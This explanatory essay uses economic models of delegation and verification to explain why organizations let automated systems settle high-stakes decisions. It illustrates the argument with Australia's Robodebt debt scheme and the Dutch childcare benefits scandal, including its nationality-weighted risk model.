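# Why organizations hand high-stakes decisions to AI: budget, time, blame and liability

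## Delegation, checking and who bears the cost of error

Organizations use automated systems to help decide who receives a welfare payment, which treatments an insurer covers, which research grants continue and which precedents a lawyer cites in court. Often the system officially only advises and a member of staff signs the decision, but the system's output may settle the matter because nobody checks it against the payslip, the medical record or the cited case. Some of these systems are language models such as ChatGPT. Several older ones applied a fixed formula or a simple score, without machine learning, but the people who ran them faced much the same incentives.

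Failing to check an AI's output is puzzling because a check can take so little effort. A lawyer can look up a cited case in minutes, and a benefits office can ask a claimant for a payslip. Yet an error can deprive someone of treatment or a job, or leave them in debt for years. Excessive trust in machines, which experiments have measured, explains part of this. Much of the rest happens because an organization pays the full cost of a check but often bears only a small part of the harm from an error.

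Delegation here means letting a system's output settle a decision, either because a rule gives the output that role or because nobody examines it in practice. Verification means checking an output against evidence before acting on it. Reading an output and finding it plausible does not count. Over-delegation means delegating when a feasible alternative, such as a human decision or the same system with an added check, has a lower total expected cost, including losses to outsiders. A high error rate alone therefore does not establish over-delegation, because the staff who made the decisions before may have done worse. Under-delegation means leaving a decision to people, or letting them override the system, when the system would have decided better.

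### Who signs and whose judgment decides

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated two things that ordinary talk about "the decision-maker" runs together. Formal authority is the right to decide. Real authority is effective control over the decision. In their model a superior and a subordinate both put effort into learning about a set of possible projects. The superior becomes informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. An informed superior picks the project she likes best. An uninformed one approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing blind could turn out worse. Her expected payoff is

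E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is the value to her of her own favorite project, α is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favorite, and g(E) is what it costs her to become informed. The subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − E)·e. If the superior informs herself in 10% of cases and the subordinate in 90%, his judgment decides 81% of the time, although her signature is on every file.

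The superior in this model approves because approval is her best choice given how little she knows, not because she is lazy or gullible. Aghion and Tirole trace the loss of control to overload, urgency and several superiors having a say in the same matter. A caseworker with a full queue and a deadline faces at least the first two.

Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, applied the distinction to AI in *Behavioural feasible set*. Park argued that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. The fit is imperfect, because Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has his own career interests. But a commercial system does reflect the choices of the vendor that trained it, and the customer cannot renegotiate them. Park calls this stacked delegation. In experiments with Meta's Llama, Park compared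 versions from before and after alignment training, the stage in which a developer fits a model to values such as safety and honesty. The later version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the context gave a legitimate reason to do so. An organization that buys such a system does not set α and may have no good way to measure it.

### When a check pays, and for whom

A small model shows why an organization might skip a check that is worth making. Suppose a system errs with probability p, and an error costs L in total, counting everyone who loses by it. A check costs c and catches a fraction d of the errors. Checking then prevents an expected loss of p·d·L per case, and society gains from it when

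p·d·L > c.

An organization that bears only a share s of the loss, while claimants, patients or taxpayers bear the remainder, gains from checking when

s·p·d·L > c.

For illustration, suppose 5% of an AI's decisions are wrong, each error causes a $10,000 loss, and checking a decision costs $40 and catches 90% of errors. Each check prevents 0.05 × 0.9 × $10,000 = $450 of expected loss, more than eleven times its cost. An organization that bears only 5% of the loss saves $22.50 by spending the $40, so it skips the check. It would start checking once its share passed $40/$450, or about 9%; below that share, it over-delegates and has no financial reason to notice.

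The problem is harder to see from inside the agency when there are many cases. Over 100,000 cases, checks would cost the agency $4 million. They would prevent $45 million in losses, of which the agency would have borne $2.25 million. A budget officer who proposed cutting the checks would be right that this would save the agency money, a net $1.75 million.

### How blame, time and money enter

Blame and liability change s, the organization's share of the cost of error. This share falls if a contract makes the vendor liable, if the people who suffer from errors seldom appeal, or if the public accepts the system's role as an excuse. Economists have modeled how different liability rules change the share, and experiments can test whether people blame a decision-maker less for following an algorithm. In the example, if a rule raised the share from 5% to 10%, checking would save the organization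 $45, more than the check costs.

Blame can also fall on an organization's own staff. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several well-known accidents with complex automated systems, and the press coverage of them. Her term "moral crumple zone" describes how responsibility can fall, by accident or by design, on a person who had limited control over what the system did. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organization for ethnographers, wrote in its description of a session with Elish that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest operator.

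A reviewer who must approve hundreds of outputs a day may not have time to check them properly, which in the model means a low d, the share of errors she catches. If the review still costs $40 in salary and administration but now catches only 5% of errors, it prevents just $25 of expected loss. Society would do better either to give her enough time or to drop the review. The organization may still want to keep it, because having a named person approve the output can reduce the organization's share of the blame.

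Time pressure makes a check feel more expensive to the person making it. The $40 covers wages, but a caseworker with a daily quota also considers that each check pushes the next file closer to its deadline. If the check feels as if it costs $60, bearing 10% of the loss no longer gives the caseworker enough reason to make it.

Even a very small increase in c can matter. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review AI suggestions for greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Some participants only had to flag wrong figures. Those who also had to type in the right ones made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Some participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, which should work like a higher s, but the bonus had no consistent effect, a result that fits the model badly. Attitude to AI predicted performance better than anything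 else the team measured, with skeptics catching more errors. The participants were online workers doing a short task for small sums, so the bonus result is weak evidence of how a large liability judgment would affect a company. Still, it is a reason not to assume that human reviewers respond smoothly to incentives.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that earlier experiments produced conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people follow wrong output more often. It suggests that the effect depends on the task.

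Budgets and contracts can add a reward for output that nobody has checked. Call the reward r. The organization or its contractor now checks only when

s·p·d·L > c + r.

With a 10% share and a $40 check, a bonus of $10 for each file closed on the day is enough to change the decision about whether to check. Contingency payments, which depend on the result, have a stronger effect because they can make an error profitable. For example, a contractor that keeps 10% of the value of every claim it refuses would earn $300 by wrongly refusing a $3,000 claim. If all the errors are wrongful refusals and checking reverses 4.5% of cases, the contractor loses $13.50 in expected fees per case checked, on top of the $40 cost of the check.

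### Workers who save effort

The discussion so far has treated the organization as a single decision-maker, but an individual employee with a workload to manage chooses whether to delegate a decision to AI. That employee's interests differ from the employer's even when the employer bears the entire financial loss from an error.

The economist Joshua Gans derives this result formally in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). He starts from the observation that AI systems do well on one task and badly on another that looks almost the same. Users see a system's average quality but not its reliability on the task at hand. Let R be the error a task can tolerate divided by the average error workers actually meet. Delegating without a check is then worth 1 − 1/R to the organization, and not using the system is worth zero, so the organization wants delegation only when R is at least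 1. A worker who does the task by hand spends private effort, worth c_e on the same scale, so she delegates whenever 1 − 1/R ≥ −c_e, or equivalently when R ≥ 1/(1 + c_e).

If c_e is 0.25, the worker delegates down to R = 0.8. At R = 0.9 she still hands the task over, because she saves 0.25 of effort, even though the organization loses about 0.11 per task. Gans states that this gap between her interest and the organization's comes from the effort saved, and does not assume that she escapes part of the loss. Raising the organization's liability would not close the gap unless managers passed the pressure on to her. If nobody paid her to do the task carefully, it is fair to count her effort as well, which would sometimes justify delegating. But when her salary pays for careful work, she keeps the saving while her employer or a third party bears the loss.

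Gans also uses the model to offer one reason why managers adopt systems that disappoint their staff. He compares a system to a bridge with two spans, one 2 meters long and the other 8. The average span is 5 meters, but a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the longer span, so the average she experiences is 6.8 meters. Workers likewise encounter a system's weak areas more often than a benchmark that weights all areas equally would suggest. In the baseline version of the model, the benchmark overstates R by a factor of two, and a range of systems pass the organization's test even though using them unchecked loses value. Mandatory checks add the most value in this range, where systems are almost good enough. These results are theoretical, and Gans does not estimate the size of the gap in any real workplace.

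Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's *Delegation and Verification under AI* (2026) lets the worker choose how hard to check as well. Its condition for checking has the same form as the one above, but subtracts the cost of redoing the work when a check finds an error. A rational worker either does the task by hand, delegates it and checks the result, or delegates it without checking. The worker switches abruptly between these options at thresholds, so two employees with nearly equal skill at spotting errors can behave quite differently. A better AI can also lower the quality of the work by leading people who are poor at checking to stop doing the task themselves, though good checkers gain from the same tool. One of the modeled remedies, a reward for visible checking, leads a wider range of workers to check.

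One clinician's reading of 38 chest X-ray cases illustrates the model. Success meant matching the experts on all 14 possible findings. The clinician succeeded in about 17 cases alone, and the AI in 14. With the AI's output, the clinician succeeded in 15 and took about a third less time per case. A difference of two cases proves nothing about clinicians in general, and the exercise shows only how to fit the model to data. But if AI did make clinicians faster and slightly less accurate, an employer who measures throughput would be slow to detect the loss of accuracy.

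Such savings can also harm a whole profession. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, treats the combined effect as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. Each user gains by skipping checks, but the shared standard for reliable work declines. Each user again bears only a small share s of the harm, and colleagues and readers bear the rest.

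### Automation bias

Real workers, unlike those in these models, make mistakes about the system. One such mistake is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other available evidence contradicts it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, divide it into errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, where they act on wrong advice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the bias has been found in aviation, monitoring tasks and AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

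The clearest measurement in medicine comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists had the image in front of them throughout, so the difficulty of obtaining evidence cannot explain the drop. In the checking model's terms, reviewers who might have been expected to catch about 80% of errors caught about 20% to 46%. The system was a simulation with a high error rate, so these percentages should not be applied to a working clinic.

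*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an output when it is harder to corroborate, and that attached explanations do not reliably help. High accuracy can also increase the bias. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more such errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

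Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring in at least one case. In the randomized trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their own. Notes from doctors who had the chatbot's help were nearly indistinguishable from notes from doctors who didn't, which is evidence against wholesale copying. The result does not show how the doctors would have responded to a wrong assessment, which Dratsch's experiment tested.

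The right remedy depends on whether reviewers skip checks out of bias or as a rational decision. Training and better interfaces may help a reviewer who trusts the system too much, but they do little for one who knows the risk and has too many files to check each one before the deadline.

### When delegation is the better choice

Humans also make errors, sometimes more often than AI systems do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, cites research suggesting that algorithms may make better bail decisions than biased or inattentive judges, and that AI systems can diagnose better than many doctors. Caputo adds that once people find a fault in an algorithm, they can often correct it in a way that may be impossible with human decision-makers.

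To include this in the earlier example, suppose that staff working by hand err in 8% of cases and cost $100 per case, while the cost of running the system is negligible. These figures are also illustrative.

| Arrangement | Handling cost | Expected loss from errors | Total cost | Cost to an organization bearing 5% of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide by hand | $100 | $800 | $900 | $140 |
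| System without a check | $0 | $500 | $500 | $25 |
| System with a check | $40 | $50 | $90 | $42.50 |

A manager who replaces the staff with the unchecked system saves $400 a case and can truthfully report fewer errors. This is still over-delegation, because a feasible check would save another $410. Refusing the system altogether would cost the most. But if the staff erred in only 2% of cases, their total cost would be $300 a case, less than that of the unchecked system.

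Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice in favor of one's own judgment, even with evidence that the advice is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. In their experiment, 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public completed a target identification task, and the cadets' trust was better calibrated. Kahn and colleagues think training may be the reason but say they cannot prove it.

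Caution can also perpetuate itself. In Gans's model, people who use a system only for tasks where they already trust it never learn that a newer version has improved at other tasks, so they keep doing by hand what the system now does well.

### What would show that a delegation went too far

The most useful evidence comes from comparing a random sample of the system's actual decisions with the underlying records. This gives p for the real workload, which a benchmark might not. The rate of successful appeals is a poor substitute. It can mislead in either direction, because people who give up are not counted and those who persist may have unusually strong cases.

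A low override rate is also ambiguous, since reviewers may be agreeing with good output or not reading it. Planting known errors in the queue, much as Dratsch and colleagues did with mammograms, would directly measure d, the share of errors that reviewers catch. An auditor would then need the full cost of the check, any delay it causes people whose cases were right all along, and an estimate of how staff would have decided the same cases. L is usually the hardest figure to get, because the people who bear most of the loss keep no accounts that the organization sees.

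## Robodebt: automated welfare debts in Australia

Between July 2015 and November 2019 the Australian government demanded money from about 433,000 current and former welfare recipients for debts that it had no legal basis to claim. The Department of Human Services calculated the debts with an automated process that became known as Robodebt. The process used a fixed formula that divided a year's pay into equal parts, and involved no machine learning. Claimants sued, and a later government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes.

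### How averaging created debts

Australian law bases income support on what a person earns each fortnight, so that people get help when their earnings are low, but the tax office holds figures that employers report for a whole year or part of one. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a computer compared the employer's figure with the income the person had declared. If they differed, the department wrote to the person and asked for an explanation online. If the person did not reply, did not explain the difference, or agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period, often all 26 fortnights of the year, and recalculated each fortnight's benefit as if the average were the person's real income. The department claimed back any benefits above the recalculated amount, often with a 10% penalty,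 by cutting current benefits, taking tax refunds or sending in debt collectors.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and receives a benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Dividing that by 26 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 on benefit. If earning A$1,000 in a fortnight would have cut her benefit by A$500, she appears to owe 13 × A$500 = A$6,500, or A$7,150 with the penalty, when she actually owes nothing. The average also understates her pay in the fortnights when she worked, but she claimed no benefit then, so nothing offsets the false debt.

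The formula is accurate for someone with the same pay all year. Before Robodebt, officials occasionally used averaging, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the pay was regular. Without such evidence, averaging was unreliable, and the department knew this early. Its own 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of those differences may have been small or in the recipient's favor, so the figure does not mean that 95% of people owed nothing.

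### Who did the checking, before and after

The department had matched its records against tax data for years, but a mismatch only made a file eligible for review. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department could claim a debt only after this review.

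Robodebt was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken the officers 43 years at their old pace. The main cost of checking was staff time, and every A$100 of it per file would have added about A$87 million to the total. The department expected the reviews to save A$1.1 billion before costs, or roughly A$1,270 each. If those savings had been real, it could have paid for a fairly thorough check of every file and still saved money. But checks would also have removed the false debts and the savings that came from them. In terms of the checking model, an undetected error was a gain to the government rather than a cost.

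The checking still had to be done, and the department moved that work to recipients. They had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some people did not want a former boss to know they had claimed welfare. An officer could legally require an employer to hand over records, but a former employee could only ask, so the same evidence probably became harder to get. In a 2014 paper proposing the idea, officials suggested promoting it as a way to relieve third parties, such as employers, of a regulatory burden.

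The Royal Commission found that the projected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Many letters went to old addresses. Other people confirmed the employer's annual total because it was correct, without being warned that the department would then average it. By January 27, 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

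Adding a person to the process did not solve the problem. In the version that began in July 2015, staff handled cases manually but still relied on the tax data when a recipient did not respond. In 2017 Alan Tudge, then minister for human services, had a manual step added before any averaged debt was calculated. Averaging continued, and recipients still had to disprove the result. A human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve an output before it takes effect, offered little protection when that person had no payslip to check the output against.

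Under the old method, officers never opened most of the files with discrepancies, so they must have missed some real overpayments. The department could have kept the automated matching, started with the most promising files, and obtained employers' records before claiming a debt. That would have recovered less than the forecast, but the forecast included debts that did not exist. The department therefore delegated far too much to Robodebt, when it could feasibly have continued its earlier practice with more staff.

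### Savings booked before the test

The idea came from the department's compliance branch in mid-2014, when its managers were under pressure to do more reviews. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that Tenille Collins, an assistant director, objected that year that the proposal was going forward without testing. Scott Morrison, who became minister for social services that December, publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat" and made clear to senior officials that he wanted budget savings from his portfolio.

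A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on March 25, 2015. The May budget included it in a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure. The department then piloted the measure on 2,600 people in May and June. About 60% did not respond to attempts to contact them, far more than the budget costing had assumed. Officials drafted a briefing on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the department's head. But according to a November 2015 email cited by the Attorney-General's Department, Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible, had advised that the briefing would not go to her.

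The pilot gave the department strong reason to doubt that the debts were accurate, but much less reason to doubt the savings. The department could bill anyone who didn't reply based on their average income, so a low response rate made the results less accurate but increased the number of automatic debts.

The forecast also treated discrepancies as evidence of money owed, although a discrepancy could have an innocent cause. It did not account for the fact that officers had already reviewed the roughly 20,000 most suspicious files from each year, which had probably yielded most of the money. Still, the government extended the scheme to two more financial years in its mid-year budget update of 2015, and to another three a year later. The second extension contributed significantly to the government's plan for a balanced budget.

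In September 2016 the department expanded the online system from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week, starting as many cases each week as its officers had once reviewed in a year. Nobody had tested the screens with recipients, which the department had scheduled for 2017. The Royal Commission concluded that stopping was never an option because of the focus on savings and on keeping the budget's promises.

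### How the scheme survived legal advice and tribunal rulings

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that debts calculated by averaging might not be lawful. Policy staff gave similar advice. In February 2015, Morrison signed a document stating that the proposal would need new legislation. Parliament would have had to retrospectively change the rules under which people had received benefits years before. The Royal Commission thought that such a bill would certainly have met parliamentary and public opposition.

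The officials who drafted the Cabinet proposal avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging. They wrote that the measure needed no legislation and would not change how the department assessed income. Withnell had already removed the words "smoothing," "averaging" and "apportioning" from an earlier document, along with the reference to legislative change.

Recipients who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal sometimes won. In several cases its members set aside debts because an average alone could not prove what someone had earned, and on March 8, 2017, one member found averaging unlawful for that reason. The department did not appeal. An appeal might have led to a ruling against the whole scheme, while accepting a loss meant giving up at most one debt. The department collected other evidence in the individual cases, as the tribunal directed, and kept averaging everyone else's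 income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. The Department of Social Services gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging "as a last resort" and at first withheld the 2014 advice. When the department later handed over that advice, officials explained the contradiction by falsely claiming that the scheme had changed in the meantime. The Ombudsman's report in April found that the system met legal requirements, and ministers cited the report for years to defend the scheme.

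In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that the law did not permit averaging tax data in this way. Officials never had it finalized and did not act on it. The government changed its position only because of two Federal Court cases. In the first, the department recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling, but it also agreed to ask the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady income. The government settled the second case and, on November 19, announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged data.

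### What people paid and what came back

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts, or about A$4,100 per person, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court judgment that approved the first class-action settlement. The government had recovered about A$751 million of this from roughly 381,000 people. In 2020 it promised to refund that money and cancel the unpaid debts. The Royal Commission put the refunds at A$746 million.

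The 2021 settlement added A$112 million. By then the claimants had alleged that the government knew it was acting unlawfully, and the inquiry later published thousands of documents, many of which their lawyers had not had in 2021. In 2024 two claimants relied on this evidence when they sought to reopen the case and add a claim of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which an official knowingly or recklessly exceeds their powers and harms someone. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more. Federal Court judge Beach (2026) approved the agreement on June 23, 2026, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Up to A$475 million is for compensation, A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. A litigation funder receives A$35 million from the compensation pool.

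Claimants can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 if the government took money from them on the basis of an averaged debt, unless they turned out to owe at least that much. Most others who faced such a debt can get A$1,000 if they show that it harmed them. They can instead seek an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for a recognized psychiatric illness. Some people died by suicide after receiving debt notices, and close relatives who became mentally ill as a result can also claim. Beach wrote that no sum could adequately compensate for the suffering. The court heard estimates that the fixed payments would be complete by February 2027 and the individually assessed ones by July 2028.

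The government lost money too. In *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Shorten quoted the Royal Commission's estimate that running, suspending and unwinding the scheme had cost A$971.4 million, or A$565.2 million after subtracting its savings. That implies savings of about A$406 million, less than a quarter of the savings projected for the 2015 package alone. The second settlement could raise the net cost above A$1.1 billion. Most of this expense came after the government had stopped issuing the debts, but the projected savings had been in the budget since 2015, so an official who approved the scheme could take credit for them long before anyone had to pay for the errors.

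### How officials and ministers explained their part

Campbell accepted in her evidence that the Cabinet proposal was likely to mislead, but called her failure to correct it an oversight. Holmes did not believe her and concluded that Campbell had known it was misleading and stayed silent. Holmes accepted that Tudge believed the Cabinet decision bound him to continue, but not that this justified leaving the basic problems unexamined. Another minister, Stuart Robert, publicly defended the debts with statistics that, in Holmes's view, he knew could not be right. The Goulburn Post quotes Robert's reply that he had worked hard to get legal advice and close the scheme.

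Morrison told the inquiry that officials had described averaging to him as an established practice. Holmes rejected this evidence as untrue. She found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he never asked why the stated need for legislation had disappeared within weeks.

Holmes referred Morrison and five officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. *Inspector's Report into the National Anti-Corruption Commission's decision not to investigate referrals* (2024) focused on how the commissioner had acted after declaring a conflict of interest. A deputy commissioner then led an investigation. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published on March 11, found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the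 2015 proposal, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of that department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission referred neither for prosecution because key admissions made during its investigation are not admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

The commission found no corrupt conduct by Morrison, Campbell or the other two officials, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) said the result cleared him of misleading Cabinet and showed that his evidence had not been untrue. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the commission found that he failed to realize the advice was misleading because of shortcomings in the departments. The two inquiries thus differ on how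 responsible the minister was, though both found that officials had concealed the use of averaging.

### Was the budget the main cause?

The Royal Commission also described careless legal work, deference to ministers and hostility toward welfare recipients. Careless legal work explains some of the early mistakes. The two officials who developed the idea were not lawyers and misread a provision that allows averaging only in specific circumstances. On January 6, 2017, their department still had no legal advice of its own on how the scheme used averaging. But ignorance of the law cannot be the main cause, since the other department's lawyers raised the problem before the budget and officials then hid it. They had a reason to, because the promised savings were impossible without averaging.

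Deference is harder to separate from the budget. Holmes concluded that in 2015 Wilson had avoided asking how the measure would work, partly because the minister wanted it to proceed. But six months before Morrison took over the portfolio, compliance staff had already proposed income averaging. Deference helps to explain why senior people did not object, but they were deferring largely to a demand for savings.

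Hostility toward recipients influenced where the government looked for money and how little it valued their time. The inquiry heard that welfare fraud was minuscule, but ministers talked about fraud and honest mistakes together. In 2017 Tudge used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which Holmes called an abuse of power. But a wish to punish would not by itself explain design choices such as leaving out a telephone number, which the inquiry found had a financial motive.

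The budget explanation is weakest after early 2017. By then the online system had failed, the department was hiring large numbers of temporary staff, and it was becoming clear that the savings would never reach the forecast, so a government that cared only about money might have stopped. Much of what Holmes found about these years looks more like blame avoidance, or choosing an action because it lowers the blame one expects if things go wrong. She inferred, for example, that Campbell had stopped the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers from delivering a nearly finished report because its criticisms would damage the department's reputation and her own. Holmes also noted that if Musolino, the department's chief lawyer, had given frank advice in 2018, people would have asked why she had not given it in 2017. These are inferences about motive, and the anti-corruption commission later cleared both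 women of corrupt conduct.

The two motives also reinforced each other. Each month of averaging added debts that the government would have to refund if it admitted the method was unlawful, so delay made the admission more expensive. Holmes recommended that future budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on whether they do. For measures like this one, she also recommended documenting the assumptions behind the projected savings. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of her recommendations, at least in principle.

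## Dutch welfare: the childcare benefits scandal and Amsterdam's abandoned model

The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and often ordered them to repay everything they had received. Officials chose which claims to review partly with a machine-learning model, introduced in 2013, whereas Robodebt had used a fixed formula. The model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. But much of the damage came from harsh recovery rules and from decisions people made without the model. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. At the time, Amsterdam's city government was developing its own model to screen welfare applications, which it later tested on real applicants and abandoned.

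### How the model selected claims

The Netherlands introduced the benefit in 2005 to pay part of the cost of registered childcare. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), it covers up to 96% of the cost for families on low incomes and 33.3% for those on high incomes. Parents estimate their income beforehand and receive an advance, usually before anyone has checked the claim. The tax authority works out the correct amount after the year ends, and parents who received too much must repay the difference.

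The director of the tax authority's benefits office said the model was meant to catch mistakes early, to spare parents large repayments later. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the most detailed account of how the model worked. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications and kept adding new ones, which is what the office meant by "self-learning." Training produced a scorecard with a value for each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare provider. Each month the model used the scorecard to give every application or change a risk score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for those that more closely resembled past incorrect applications. The 100 with the highest scores went to officials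 for review.

The officials did not know why the model had selected an application. They could look up the parent's details (including nationality), phone the parent, ask for documents or arrange a meeting at an office. If an unusually long distance had raised the score, confirming two addresses might have settled the matter. Because officials did not know the reason, they had to examine the whole application or ask the parent for evidence, which made each check more work. Amnesty International found that the tax authority also consistently refused to tell parents which information it considered wrong or missing. Meanwhile, it could hold back their payments.

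One indicator recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The director said that not being Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high score by itself. The data protection authority confirmed from scorecards that the model used this indicator from at least March 2016 until October 2018, and the tax authority said the model had used it since 2013. Staff removed it because retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors, which suggests they had judged it only by its predictive value. The data protection authority concluded that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. Non-citizens can claim the benefit if they live in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence.

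In July 2017, the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019, the director acknowledged that the authority's statements had been wrong or incomplete. The state secretary for finance later confirmed that the government endorsed the regulator's conclusions (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021).

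### How small errors became large debts

Under what became known as the all-or-nothing approach, the tax authority could reclaim all the benefits it had paid a flagged parent, and stop future ones, over a trivial mistake. A missing signature on the childcare contract was enough, as was a late or incomplete payment of the parent's share of the cost.

Suppose two families each spend €12,500 on real childcare but forget to sign the contract. The low-income family received 96% of the cost in benefits and must repay all €12,000. The high-income family received, and must repay, about €4,200. The same mistake costs the poorer family almost three times as much.

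A second rule made such debts harder to repay. If the tax authority had labeled parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, it assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without looking for evidence of either, and refused to let them pay in installments. According to Amnesty International, the authority used the threshold only to process thousands of payment-plan requests faster. The authority delegated too much to a very simple rule. Demanding the full sum immediately did not make a family any more able to pay. Reading a file for signs of intent would have taken some staff time, but a family that had to find €12,000 at once could lose its home.

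The legislature shared the responsibility. Michiel van Nispen, a member of parliament who led a later inquiry, said when presenting its findings that the benefits law had moved large financial risks onto citizens and had no hardship clause to let officials depart from the rules in individual cases. He also said that Article 26, whose meaning parliament had left unclear, played a part in the all-or-nothing approach (van Nispen, 2024).

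Under these rules, better checking could have helped only some parents. A careful review would have cleared a parent whom the model had flagged for no good reason, but not one whose contract really lacked a signature, because the official would have found the mistake and applied the rule.

### The pressure to recover money

From 2011, political decisions pushed the benefits office to concentrate on fraud. The pressure grew after the "Bulgarian fraud," in which a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, collected benefits in their names, then gave them some cash and took them home. The scheme exploited a weakness in the system of paying benefits in advance. The tax authority's harsh approach caught both organized identity fraud and parents who had paid a nursery late, although the two have little in common.

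Amnesty International, citing the first parliamentary inquiry, reports that the tax authority also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods, including the model. A wrongful recovery counted toward that target as much as a correct one, at least until the parent won an appeal. The all-or-nothing approach strengthened the incentive to recover money, because the authority could reclaim a whole year's benefits over a minor error. Nobody has measured how far the target changed officials' decisions in individual cases, but it gave their managers little reason to look for recoveries that were too large.

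The lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer, set up the first inquiry in 2020 to find out what ministers had known about the harsh approach. According to the tax information service Nextens, its report concluded that the cabinet, parliament, two ministries, the courts and the tax authority had all failed, often under pressure from overheated political demands to fight fraud. The committee for the second inquiry, which examined why this could happen, concluded that all three branches of government had been blind to the unjust treatment of citizens, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the committee also found that politicians and the press had created hype about fraud.

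### How much harm did the model cause?

A rough calculation suggests the model did not pick out most of the victims. At 100 applications a month, it would have sent officials about 7,200 from 2013 through 2018, and some of those must have been in order. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and the government had already paid 19,000 of them at least €30,000 each. The monthly number may have varied, but it would need to have been several times higher for the model to account for most cases. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

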